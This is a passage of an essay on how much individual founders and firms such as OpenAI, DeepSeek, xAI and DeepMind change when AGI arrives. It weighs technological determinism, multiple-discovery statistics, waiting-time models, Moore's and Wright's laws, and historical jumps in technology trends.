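People who fell out with OpenAI's leaders have generally gone on building AI elsewhere. Seven of them founded Anthropic (Fortune, 2026), Musk started xAI, and Murati and Sutskever now run their own companies. Each departure took some talent from OpenAI but gave the industry another well-funded competitor. So far, quarrels among founders have mostly spread the effort across more companies, which forecasters should take into account if they expect such quarrels to delay AGI.

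### Liang Wenfeng's own money

Liang Wenfeng ran a hedge fund, High-Flyer, so he didn't have to persuade investors when he founded DeepSeek. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would "explore the essence of AGI", and it set up DeepSeek a month later. Liang told 暗涌Waves in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that AGI was probably one of the hardest things High-Flyer could do next. Fortune (2025) adds a more practical reason, which is that High-Flyer was under pressure from Chinese regulators and the government favoured AI.

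DeepSeek took no outside money until May 2026, when it raised RMB 50 billion (roughly $7 billion). According to The Low Down, Liang, its founder, supplied 40 percent of that. Minutes of his meeting with investors leaked in July, and ChinaTalk interpreted them as showing that he really does put AGI ahead of revenue. He had considered shutting down DeepSeek's consumer products because the company put so little effort into them. A founder with that much control can also slow his company down. Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused another funding round and postponed the company's stock-market listing.

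Liang also doesn't seem to be in a hurry. DeepSeek's researchers rarely work overtime and spend about half their time on projects of their own choosing. He thinks good ideas require this. A founder can be entirely committed to AGI without trying to reach it as fast as possible, so forecasters can't infer how fast he will move from the strength of his belief.

DeepSeek has probably not changed AGI's arrival date much so far. Chinese models trail American ones by several months, so DeepSeek's work brings AGI forward only if the leaders learn from it or feel competitive pressure from it. Both have probably happened to some extent. DeepSeek publishes its models, and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* credits two of its designs with cutting the cost of running a model enough to set off a price war among Chinese developers. But the full RMB 50 billion is less than 1 percent of what the five largest American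 spenders plan to invest in 2026. Liang told investors that Huawei had allocated 16,000 of its newest AI chips to DeepSeek, fewer than Huawei sold to larger internet companies.

### A data centre in 122 days

Musk's first large data centre for xAI is the standard example of a founder building faster than others think possible. xAI started in July 2023, and by September 2024 it had switched on Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk said the project took 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that others had told it to expect 24 months.

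The true saving was less than 20 months, because xAI moved into a closed Electrolux factory instead of starting with an empty field, as Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* explains. It also didn't wait for the electricity grid. According to Latitude Media, the site opened with an 8-megawatt grid connection and about a dozen gas turbines, and the pollution brought an immediate backlash. Any company could have done this, but few were willing to accept the complaints.

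Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) of the research firm SemiAnalysis asked whether Colossus was a one-off, and the second Colossus suggests it wasn't. xAI took six months to bring it to 200 megawatts, compared with around 15 months for other large clusters, according to a SemiAnalysis figure cited by Bisnow. The nine-month difference is a fairer estimate of how much time Musk's methods save on one site.

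This doesn't mean that Musk has brought AGI nine months closer, because as long as chips are scarcer than buildings, a company that finishes early mainly takes chips that would have gone to others. The method would matter more if chips were piling up for lack of buildings and power. In that case, if every developer finished its sites nine months sooner, AGI would arrive five to nine months earlier, depending on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute.

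### Where money and determination fell short

Google has had plenty of both since ChatGPT, and it has made Gemini its researchers' main task. Even so, it reorganised DeepMind in August 2026, after what Nolan describes as model delays and a string of high-profile exits (*Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). Hassabis became Alphabet's chief scientist (eNCA, *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division*, 2026). Four of Google's most respected engineers and researchers, Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat, left to found Discovery Loop (Constantin, *Google DeepMind shakeup*, 2026). In 2020, Gwern had criticised Google Brain for lacking vision and singled out Le's group as the occasional exception.

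Google had far more money and chips than OpenAI in 2015 and still has more than most of its rivals, but it has not been able to gain a lasting lead. It remains among the leading developers, so it has failed only relative to what it spends.

Hassabis's case shows that a founder's wishes may count for little once somebody else pays. According to 新智元, he and his co-founders had made Google promise an ethics board, a ban on military uses and a good deal of independence. The ethics board met once, and DeepMind's leaders then spent years trying to regain their independence with a $5 billion plan, to which the investor Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion. Google refused because AI had become too important to its search and cloud businesses. The talks ended in 2021, and two years later Pichai decided what DeepMind would work on.

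### Great Founder Theory

Samo Burja, who studies how institutions rise and decline, explains history through decisive individuals in what he calls Great Founder Theory. He argues that most organisations imitate others and work rather badly, and that a few exceptional founders create the ones that shape a society. He calls a person or close-knit group that can do new things a "live player", and one that can only follow a script a "dead player". A founder's hardest problem is succession, because the successor needs both the founder's power and skill.

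Burja's theory fits OpenAI and Google in 2020 well. It fits Google in 2023 less well, since a supposed dead player reorganised its research within months of a shock. An outsider often can't tell live players from dead ones until they have acted, which is too late for a forecast. DeepMind now offers a better test. Its new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, is a senior vice president who reports to Pichai, and it still has Google's chips and money. If Burja is right about succession, DeepMind should lose ground over the next few years despite those resources.

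Burja thinks that a few individuals decide when AGI arrives, but unlike many who share that view, he doesn't think it is near. Helm-Burger reports in *A bet for Samo Burja* that Burja said in a podcast interview he would bet on AGI arriving in perhaps 20 to 50 years, not within five. By that account, he reasons that AGI needs fundamental scientific advances, which come slowly and erratically, and that the excitement over chatbots is distracting the scientists who might make them. If great founders are rare and AGI is a scientific problem, it may have to wait for someone who hasn't appeared yet.

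Helm-Burger, an AI safety researcher, accepted all those premises and still offered Burja $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years. He expected language models to become good enough to help scientists find the missing ideas by testing many quickly. The two men's forecasts differed by decades, but not because they disagreed about founders.

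## Whether someone else would have done it soon after

OpenAI's bet on scaling brought AGI forward by 10 to 16 months only if the rest of the industry would have needed two more years to make the same bet. Every claim about how much one person changed the date depends on a similar guess. If a rival would have done the same thing a month later, the first person's determination brought AGI forward by only about a month. Estimating how much individuals matter therefore requires estimating replaceability, the degree to which another actor would have stepped in soon after.

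### The determinist argument

Technological determinists think that almost everybody is replaceable. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, start from the fact that technologies depend on earlier ones. Nobody could invent the telescope before learning to grind lenses. They infer that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, and that AI able to replace human workers entirely is one of them. (Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett who estimated how much compute goes into algorithmic innovations.)

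Part of their evidence is that isolated societies develop similar technologies and institutions. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet when they met in 1519 both had irrigated fields, street grids, currency and tax officials. The rest of their evidence is that inventors often come up with the same thing independently at about the same time. Charles Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone.

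The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. The company benefits if engineers believe that somebody will build the technology anyway. This is a reason to check the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Despite what their title suggests, Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology. They claim only that people cannot permanently do without one that brings quick and overwhelming advantages. Countries could hold back nuclear power because they had coal and gas, and human cloning because any competitive benefit would take decades or longer. The American government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years, so it failed if the aim was to stop encryption. But a five-year delay to AGI would make Hassabis's forecast of two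 to three years badly wrong.

Inevitability also doesn't imply that AGI is near. The debater Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the essay, had a median estimate in 2023 that AGI was 40 years away.

### From chips to GPT-4 in two years

The essay's only evidence about AI itself is the timing of GPT-4. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so it took about two years for someone to start a serious attempt and finish it.

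This limits how long the necessary chips can have existed before anyone used them this way. That time may have been even shorter, because chips scattered around the world can't be used for a single training run until somebody puts them in one place.

This evidence doesn't put an upper limit on how long the world would have waited for a model like GPT-4 without OpenAI. GPT-4 came from the company that had bet most heavily on scaling, so the two years measure how long the most eager company took and don't show what the next most eager would have done. It is also a single case, which we know about because it succeeded. If another method became affordable in 2015 and nobody has tried it yet, this kind of evidence could not include it.

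A forecaster who had assumed that GPT-4 would arrive as soon as the chips existed would have predicted it two years too early. Two years is a long time in AI forecasting, because effective compute grows about a hundredfold in that time at the current rate.

### Counting inventions that happened twice

Determinists have long collected examples of simultaneous discovery. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, went further in 1961, proposing that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". On his view, a discovery made by only one person is the exception that needs explaining, and the explanation is often that someone else was working toward it and stopped on hearing the news.

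The psychologist Dean Simonton later looked for a pattern in such lists. According to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *Progression of the Inevitable*, Simonton combined several of them into 1,546 cases and counted how many discoveries had two finders, how many had three, and so on. The counts fitted a Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that have many opportunities to happen:

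P(*k* finders) = e^(−μ) × μ^*k* ÷ *k*!

Here μ is the average number of people who make each possible discovery. Kelly takes the fit as a sign that inventors are interchangeable, since chance seems to determine who discovers what.

But the same formula also covers discoveries that nobody makes. If μ is 1, for example, 37 percent of possible discoveries have exactly one finder, 26 percent have several, and 37 percent have none. In a 1978 paper summarized in *Abstracts 1-199*, Simonton concluded that discoveries were not probable enough to avoid "a large proportion of total failures", so progress was to a large extent indeterminate. He also thought luck played too big a part for the great-genius theory to explain progress any better. In 1979 he tested the explanations on 579 multiple discoveries and 789 scientists and inventors, and chance explained the data better than either the spirit of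 the times or genius. But his estimate of the failures depends on the model, because different assumptions about how scientists hear of each other's work can produce the same pattern of multiples with very different numbers of missed discoveries.

Failures matter because a catalogue of inventions made twice leaves out those that came late and those that never came. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that we usually know only of the scientists who succeeded, not how many others tried to solve the same problem and failed. He warned that if funders reduced the number of scientists working on a problem, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable" for a time.

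A better approach is to take all the discoveries in a field and measure what share had two independent discoverers. The economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects such studies. It reports that two teams independently worked out the same structure for 2.9 percent of proteins, and that a 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar risk of losing any given project to a rival. Patents give much lower figures. Between 1998 and 2014 the American patent office decided 1,329 patent disputes, against some 6.3 million successful applications, or about 0.02 percent. Kelly cites a study in which both sides could prove that they had a working model within six months of each other in 45 percent of such disputes, but this is not strong evidence that independent invention is common, because the disputes are so rare.

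Clancy then asks what would happen if the discoverer had given up. If the chance that somebody else publishes the idea is 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody does so for 20 years is 54 to 67 percent (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). At 10 percent a year, it is 12 percent. The higher rate is more realistic for important problems because they attract more people. In one database, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

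Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance only becomes obvious afterwards, because few people are working on them. In 2019, few researchers expected much from simply making language models larger, so few others were pursuing that idea. AI no longer fits this description, because everyone in the industry now believes AGI would be valuable and several companies are trying to build it.

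### What it costs to remove one actor

A simple model turns the number of backups into a delay. Suppose that *n* actors work independently, that each would succeed after *m* years on average, and that each one's chance of succeeding in the coming year never changes. Their waits then follow an exponential distribution. The chance that a given actor has not succeeded by time *t* is e^(−*t*/*m*), and the chance that none of them has is e^(−*nt*/*m*). The average wait for the first success is therefore

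*m* ÷ *n*

If each actor would take 10 years on average, five actors produce a first success after an average of 2 years and four after 2.5, so removing one of the five delays it by half a year. Removing one of two actors delays it by five years, from 5 years to 10. In general, if each of *n* actors would take *m* years on average, removing one delays the first success by *m* ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)) years, so the delay is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of actors.

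This is the delay from removing a random person before the race starts. Removing the eventual winner causes a longer delay. If the winner among five had never existed, the other four would have needed another 2.5 years on average after the date the winner succeeded, because in this model past effort doesn't bring anyone closer to success. Biographers write about winners, so they see a delay five times as long as the one a forecaster should expect without knowing who will win.

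The actors can also differ in ability. Merton thought that a scientific genius did the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. In the model, a genius or a very determined founder counts as several actors. If one of the five would succeed after 2 years on average and the other four after 10 each, the first success comes after 1.1 years on average. Without the exceptional actor it comes after 2.5 years, a delay of 1.4 years. Losing one of five equal actors who average 10 years each would delay it by only half a year.

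In AI, the chance of success doesn't stay constant either. If chips and algorithms keep improving at their current rates, a model that costs $50 million to train, as GPT-4 did, will cost about $11 million a year later and $2.5 million after two years. Many more organisations can afford the cheaper run, so a replacement turns up sooner than a constant chance would imply. For the first AGI, leaders are therefore hardest to replace at the feasibility date, when only a handful of companies can afford the training run.

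### When the others are waiting to copy

The arithmetic fails if the other actors would not have started on their own. Suppose one pioneer would succeed after 10 years on average, while four sceptical companies would each take 50 years without an example to follow. Once they saw the pioneer succeed, each would need only a year.

The time rivals take to catch up with a pioneer is weak evidence of how long they would have taken alone. With the pioneer and the four sceptics all at work, the first success comes after 5.6 years on average, and the quickest follower matches it three months later. Without the pioneer, the sceptics would have taken 12.5 years, so the pioneer brought the first success forward by almost seven years. An observer judging by the three-month gap would probably conclude that the pioneer hardly mattered.

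Three leading models from OpenAI show how quickly rivals have caught up in practice.

| Leading model | A rival that roughly matched it | Time between releases | What the rival could learn from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Jurassic-1 from AI21 Labs (August 2021) | 14 months | The published method |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic (March 2024) | 12 months | That such a model was possible, and its answers |
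| o1-preview (September 2024) | R1 from DeepSeek (January 2025) | 4 months | That longer reasoning worked, and its answers |

Release dates are only a rough guide, since OpenAI had trained GPT-4 the year before it came out. All three figures are also for rivals that had seen OpenAI succeed, so finding out what they would have done without that example requires looking at what they were doing beforehand.

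Other companies were doing very little to build a model like GPT-3 before it appeared. Many could have afforded to, but they weren't convinced it was worthwhile until they saw GPT-3. Of the cases considered here, this is the one where the waiting-time model is most misleading and OpenAI was hardest to replace.

By the time of GPT-4, other companies were scaling up without waiting for OpenAI's next model. In April 2022 Google introduced PaLM, which had three times as many parameters as GPT-3. Google had also announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. So Google already knew how to build a chatbot and followed OpenAI only in releasing one. Anthropic was a less independent rival, since its founders had come from OpenAI and brought their knowledge with them.

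The evidence from o1 is mixed. DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, so it had started similar work independently. But Epoch AI suspects that DeepSeek also trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. On the day DeepSeek released R1, another Chinese company, Moonshot, introduced its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5. Both companies had known for four months that OpenAI had made the idea work, although a future historian might still list the two models as simultaneous inventions.

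### Inventions that came late

Some inventions took far longer than they needed to. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes a study in which Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to assess whether people could have made a wide range of inventions earlier. Usually they could not, which favours the determinists. The aeroplane, for example, needed a light and powerful engine. Such engines appeared around 1880, which made powered flight feasible in the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Marginal Revolution considers this lag of about 15 years short, but it would be very large in AGI forecasting.

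The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came much later than they could have. The bicycle looks like another example. According to IEEE Spectrum, the modern design, with two equal wheels and a short drive chain, arrived more than a century after Watt's improved steam engine and decades after the locomotive, a far more complicated machine. Crawford (2022), in *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, cautions that an invention must be technically possible and have a market, so some apparent delays have an economic explanation. Even so, Potter's sample includes only inventions that somebody eventually made, so it understates the longest waits.

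Late inventions are weaker evidence about AGI than they might seem. A stethoscope is cheap to make, but for a long time doctors didn't know they were missing one. AGI is already a famous goal, and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on work towards it. But if some step towards AGI still looks unimportant to nearly everyone, it could be delayed as long as the stethoscope was.

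Luke Drago replied directly to Barnett and colleagues in *Technocalvinism*. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to serve individual people instead of replacing them, so he too has a commercial interest in the answer. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, and argues that handcarts would have been useful even without draught animals. The Greeks built an analogue computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. The recipe for Roman concrete was lost for almost two thousand years.

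These examples refute the claim that useful inventions always come soon and last. They are weaker evidence against the claim about AI, because ancient societies had fewer inventors, slower communication and less competition between rich companies.

Drago's logical objection is stronger. Barnett and colleagues exempt technologies without a decisive advantage from their claim of inevitability, but often the only way to tell whether an advantage is decisive is to see whether people developed the technology. Drago calls this unfalsifiable, because any technology that never appears can be said to have lacked a decisive advantage. Barnett and colleagues could fix this by naming the technology and a deadline in advance, as forecasters of AGI do.

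He also argues that people have steered technology before. Governments subsidised renewable energy until it could compete with fossil fuels, and the American government landed people on the Moon long before any market would have. He says AI itself came early because of people's choices: Google published the design of the Transformer, donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff expected little from it. He concludes that these choices brought us "decades closer" to general intelligence.

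That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Drago supports it by noting that experts now expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2020. But forecasts also change when forecasters correct their mistakes, such as Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress. The generous estimate for OpenAI's bet on scaling was 16 months. Drago also writes that the non-profit received a billion-dollar donation, but donors gave about a seventh of that.

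Other critics of determinism cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and didn't pass it on. Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, but his case is a poor guide to inventions, because someone else can later make an invention that one person misses, while nobody can undo a war.

Drago finds it odd that Mechanize recruits people to bring about something it regards as inevitable. Barnett and colleagues' reason is that they want it to happen sooner. But then they must believe that a few engineers can change the date, which is what forecasters are trying to predict.

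### How replaceable the leaders are now

The waiting-time model gives a rough estimate of how much removing one of today's companies would delay AGI. On its assumptions, the average gap between the first success and the second is *m* ÷ (*n* − 1), and removing a random actor causes an average delay of that gap divided by *n*. If there are five serious contenders and the gap is between 4 and 12 months, as it was for o1 and GPT-4, removing one at random would delay AGI by an average of about one to two and a half months. Removing the company that would have been first would delay it by the full 4 to 12 months.

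These figures are too low if rivals still need the leader to show them what works. They probably don't for AGI built with current methods, because several companies are already attempting it with much the same techniques. If AGI needs an idea that most researchers now dismiss, as Benson-Tilsen's argument suggests, there could be just one or two independent attempts, and a single person could again change the arrival date by years.

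The calculation also assumes that the contenders succeed or fail separately. If a fall in the stock market or an agreement to slow down held back all five, none of them could replace the others.

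## How well trend curves predicted past technologies

If inventors and founders are mostly replaceable, a technology should improve at much the same rate whoever works on it, and forecasters should be able to predict its progress by extending the trend. Researchers have tested this on dozens of technologies, mostly using price data. They use two formulas, one that assumes progress depends on time and another that assumes it depends on effort, a difference similar to the disagreement about AGI.

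### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. Ten years later, by which time he had moved to Intel, he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage a year:

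cost = *B* × e^(−*rt*)

*B* is the starting cost, *t* is the time in years, and *r* is the rate of decline. For solar panels, *r* has been about 0.10 since 1980, so the price has fallen by roughly 10 percent a year and halved every seven years.

Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, after studying aircraft factories. In his formula the cost of an aeroplane depends on how many the factory has already built:

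cost = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)

Here *x* is cumulative production, the total number made so far. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*). Wright's aeroplanes had a *w* of about 0.32, so the cost fell by about 20 percent with each doubling. If the hundredth aeroplane takes 1,000 hours of labour, the 200th takes 800 and the 400th takes 640.

Building more factories makes a technology reach a given price sooner under Wright's law, because people learn by producing, but not under Moore's law. The two laws are hard to tell apart in practice. D. Sahal pointed out in 1979 that they make the same prediction whenever cumulative production grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at rate *g* and the price falls at rate *r*, the exponent in Wright's law is *w* = *r* ÷ *g*. For example, if the number of solar panels ever made doubles every three years, a price that falls 10 percent a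 year also falls 26 percent per doubling, and no one can tell from the data whether time or effort lowered it.

### Testing the two laws on old data

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested the laws by hindcasting. They fitted each one to the data up to a past year and compared its forecasts with what happened later. Repeating this for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with records of 10 to 39 years, gave them 37,745 forecast errors.

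Wright's law made the most accurate predictions, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws, so accuracy depended much more on the technology than on the formula. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law missed, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

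Both laws' predictions become less accurate further into the future. Nagy and colleagues used data that ended in 2009 to project that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. These ranges show only the typical error, so they are narrower than the usual 95 percent limits.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why the errors grow. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk: each year it moves by the average trend plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. For a forecast *h* years ahead, based on the last *n* yearly changes,

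expected squared error = *s*² × (*n* − 1) ÷ (*n* − 3) × (*h* + *h*² ÷ *n*)

where *s* is the size of a typical yearly shock. The *h* is there because shocks pile up. The *h*² ÷ *n* is there because a mistake in the estimated trend counts again in every year of the forecast. With five yearly changes to go on, the typical error ten years ahead is five times the error one year ahead.

They checked this against 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the length of the forecast, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because years of fast improvement tend to follow one another. A version of the formula that allows for this fitted well. Beyond about 11 years, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast, although there is little data for forecasts that long.

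These are errors in price, but a forecaster of AGI needs a date. Dividing the error in the logarithm of the price by the yearly rate of decline converts it into an error in years. For a price that solar panels should reach in ten years, Farmer and Lafond's estimates for solar and the improved formula give a standard deviation of a factor of two in price, or about seven years in time. For transistors, whose price fell by about 40 percent a year, an equally long record would give a standard deviation of a little over two years.

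The technologies that improve fastest also have the largest shocks, so faster progress does little to improve forecasts of when a technology will reach a target. Under the average relationship that Farmer and Lafond found, the error for a target ten years away stays near four years however fast the technology improves. Transistors did better than average.

The tests also leave out technologies that showed no clear improvement over their whole record. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 for this reason, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. That is reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in 1960 could not have known which ones to drop. Commercial nuclear power began in 1956, and the first practical use of solar cells came in 1958. The cost of nuclear electricity in America then doubled or tripled, while the price of solar panels had fallen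 about 2,330-fold by 2013.

### Curves against experts

Experts can consider things that past prices don't show, such as a new factory design or a government's plans. If that knowledge helps, their forecasts should beat the trend curves. Jing Meng of University College London and three colleagues tested this for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They compared actual costs in 2019 with experts' earlier forecasts and with forecasts they made themselves from Moore's and Wright's laws, using only data from before each starting date.

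CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the trend curves' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and that the curves' medians were closer for five of the six technologies. The experts were overconfident. However, Meng and colleagues don't conclude that curves are better in general, because the technologies are related to one another and the forecasts covered at most ten years. Farmer and Lafond give a longer example of expert failure, in which forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

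Both methods were too pessimistic about five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because government policies and social and market forces changed the whole energy sector. So a change in what governments wanted probably shifted the curve, and the experts mostly did not allow for it, although they were free to.

### What the war orders did to costs

To separate the effect of effort on costs from the effect of time, a researcher needs products whose output rose and fell for reasons unrelated to their cost. In peacetime, low prices attract buyers, so output may rise because costs have fallen. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) studies American military production during the Second World War, when the government ordered what the military needed and later cut the orders. Ford began building its M-20 armoured car in May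 1943, reached 400 a month by September and was making far fewer by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car fell more or less continuously.

Lafond and colleagues used three sets of records. One had 152 monthly series on the labour that went into ships, aircraft and vehicles. Another had the unit cost of more than 500 products at two dates each, and the last had price indices for the War Department's contracts. Leaving aside monthly output, which turned out to matter little, the equation was

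change in log cost = *a* + *b* × change in log cumulative production

The constant *a* is the part of the fall that happens each month regardless of how many units the factories have made. It accounts for 33 percent of the fall in labour, 60 percent of the fall in unit costs and 54 percent of the fall in contract prices. Experience accounts for roughly the rest. The later journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also puts the two effects in "roughly similar proportions".

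Suppose an industry expects to reach a target price in ten years, and a government then places enough orders to make cumulative production grow twice as fast. Reaching the target would still take ten years under Moore's law, but five under Wright's law and six to seven with the wartime shares. A very determined buyer could therefore bring the date forward by three or four years, but its orders alone couldn't produce the whole price decline.

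The percentages for the split between time and experience are only approximate. When Lafond and colleagues let each category of contract have its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the new estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original one. Different assumptions about factory output before the records begin can raise the share due to time to about 70 percent. "Time" here also covers everything not specific to the product, including federal research and improvements in other industries. Much of that was also wartime effort, so the constant doesn't measure what would have happened without that effort.

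That effort was made by a state and thousands of factories, which is very different from the resolve of a few founders. Lafond and colleagues cite an older result that is more relevant to the influence of individuals. In wartime shipbuilding, the rate at which costs fell varied more between yards than between types of ship in the same yard, which suggests that managers made a difference. Someone forecasting a single yard's output would have wanted to know who ran it, but the effects of good and bad managers partly average out in the national price of ships.

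### When an industry plans to stay on its curve

Chipmakers knew about Moore's law and worked hard to stay on its curve, which weakens what may look like the best case for predicting progress from time alone. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Fairchild and Intel, argues that Moore designed it as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating competitors. Intel could not keep to it alone, because other companies had to develop the materials and manufacturing equipment. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law across the industry and created national and later international "roadmaps" to set the direction and pace of work.

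Hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government worked out what silicon technology would require over the next 15 years, according to the National Research Council's *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004). The roadmaps were detailed enough that an equipment maker could read which machines chipmakers would want and when, and it could assume its rivals were reading them too. Mollick (2006) treats Moore's law as an important example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and adds that it was really a sequence of related laws that the industry came to accept as fact through foreign competition.

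A law is also easier to keep if people can revise it. In 1975, Moore changed the doubling time in his law from one year to two. If the number of components on a chip had kept doubling every year, a chip in 1995 would have held about a thousand times as many as the revised law implied.

Others think self-fulfilling prophecy explains little of Moore's Law. *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), a post on an investor's blog, extends the curve back to machines built long before 1965, when nobody knew there was a curve to follow. It finds that the Great Depression and the world wars hardly changed the trend. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* points to similar declines in the cost of solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing. It suggests that Soviet engineers cut off from the West would also have reduced costs exponentially, though perhaps at a different pace.

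The sceptics seem right about the shape of the curve. Most of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies are industrial chemicals, and the makers of polystyrene, for example, were probably not all following a roadmap. Planning might still have made progress faster or steadier. In Farmer and Lafond's estimates, yearly shocks to transistor prices were about half the size of the yearly improvement, which is unusually steady. For memory chips, from the same industry, the shocks were 84 percent of the yearly improvement, about normal for a technology improving that fast. This rough comparison doesn't clearly show that roadmaps made prices more predictable.

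Even if the roadmaps did set the pace, they are odd evidence for the intent claim. Moore started the process, but by the 1990s a whole industry shared the intention and published it 15 years in advance. A forecaster could extrapolate the trend without knowing what any executive wanted, as long as the companies remained willing and able to keep up.

### Sudden jumps

Some technologies have jumped well ahead of their past trend. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps to help judge whether AI might make one. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. A jump of 10 to 100 years is "moderate", and one of at least 100 years is "large". A jump is "robust" if the researchers judge it a clear departure from the past trend. Of the 38 trends they examined, 20 had at least one moderate or large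 jump, and 15 had a large one. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counted ten events that were both large and robust.

The speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic, for which AI Impacts (2015) lists six jumps, is a good illustration.

| Year | What crossed | Speed in knots | Size of jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Columbus's second voyage | 5.8 | 1,465 |
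| 1884 | The steamship *Oregon* | 18.6 | 10 |
| 1919 | Bomber on the first non-stop flight | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 |
| 1957 | R-7 missile | about 10,000 | about 500 |

The first row shows a weakness of the measure. Columbus's ships were not fast, but when earlier progress has been close to zero, even a small gain counts as many centuries of progress. The missile is a more convincing case because it was about 35 times as fast as the best aircraft in the table.

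AI Impacts also chose trends in which someone already suspected a jump, so jumps are far more common in its sample than in technology generally. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to correct for this with a broader list of 50 technologies. Its author found signs of a big jump in 12 and guessed that a third of those would be confirmed by closer study, which would make 4 out of 50, or 8 percent. The author suspects that even this is too high.

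Some technologies jumped ahead of their trend because of a new physical principle, as with the atomic bomb or the telegraph. The first transatlantic cable, in 1858, increased the speed of sending a short message across the ocean by the equivalent of 2,085 years of earlier progress, according to *AI Impacts*, a collection of the case summaries. Other jumps happened without a new principle, because somebody was willing to build something much bigger than anyone had before.

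The best-known example of one person breaking a trend is the *Great Eastern*, a steamship that the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched in 1858. Brunel wanted a ship that could carry 4,000 passengers to Australia without refuelling. It was far larger than any earlier ship, and nobody built a longer one until 1899. It lost money as a passenger ship and was most useful for laying telegraph cable, including the Atlantic cable of 1866. Because of Brunel, a forecast that extrapolated the size of the largest ship would have been wrong by decades, but a forecast of the cost of carrying a passenger could have left him out.

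One builder can set a size record with a single ship, whereas changing a product's price requires changing how a whole industry makes it. Bridges have also made sudden gains in size. AI Impacts found eight jumps in the length of the longest span that each equaled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Most of the evidence that curves predict well comes from prices, but the first AGI will be a single system that one developer trains. In that respect it is more like the largest ship than the average cost of a solar panel, so the good record of price curves probably understates how much one determined developer could change the date. That developer may not profit from being first, as the *Great Eastern* didn't make money despite its record size.

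### From a price to a first

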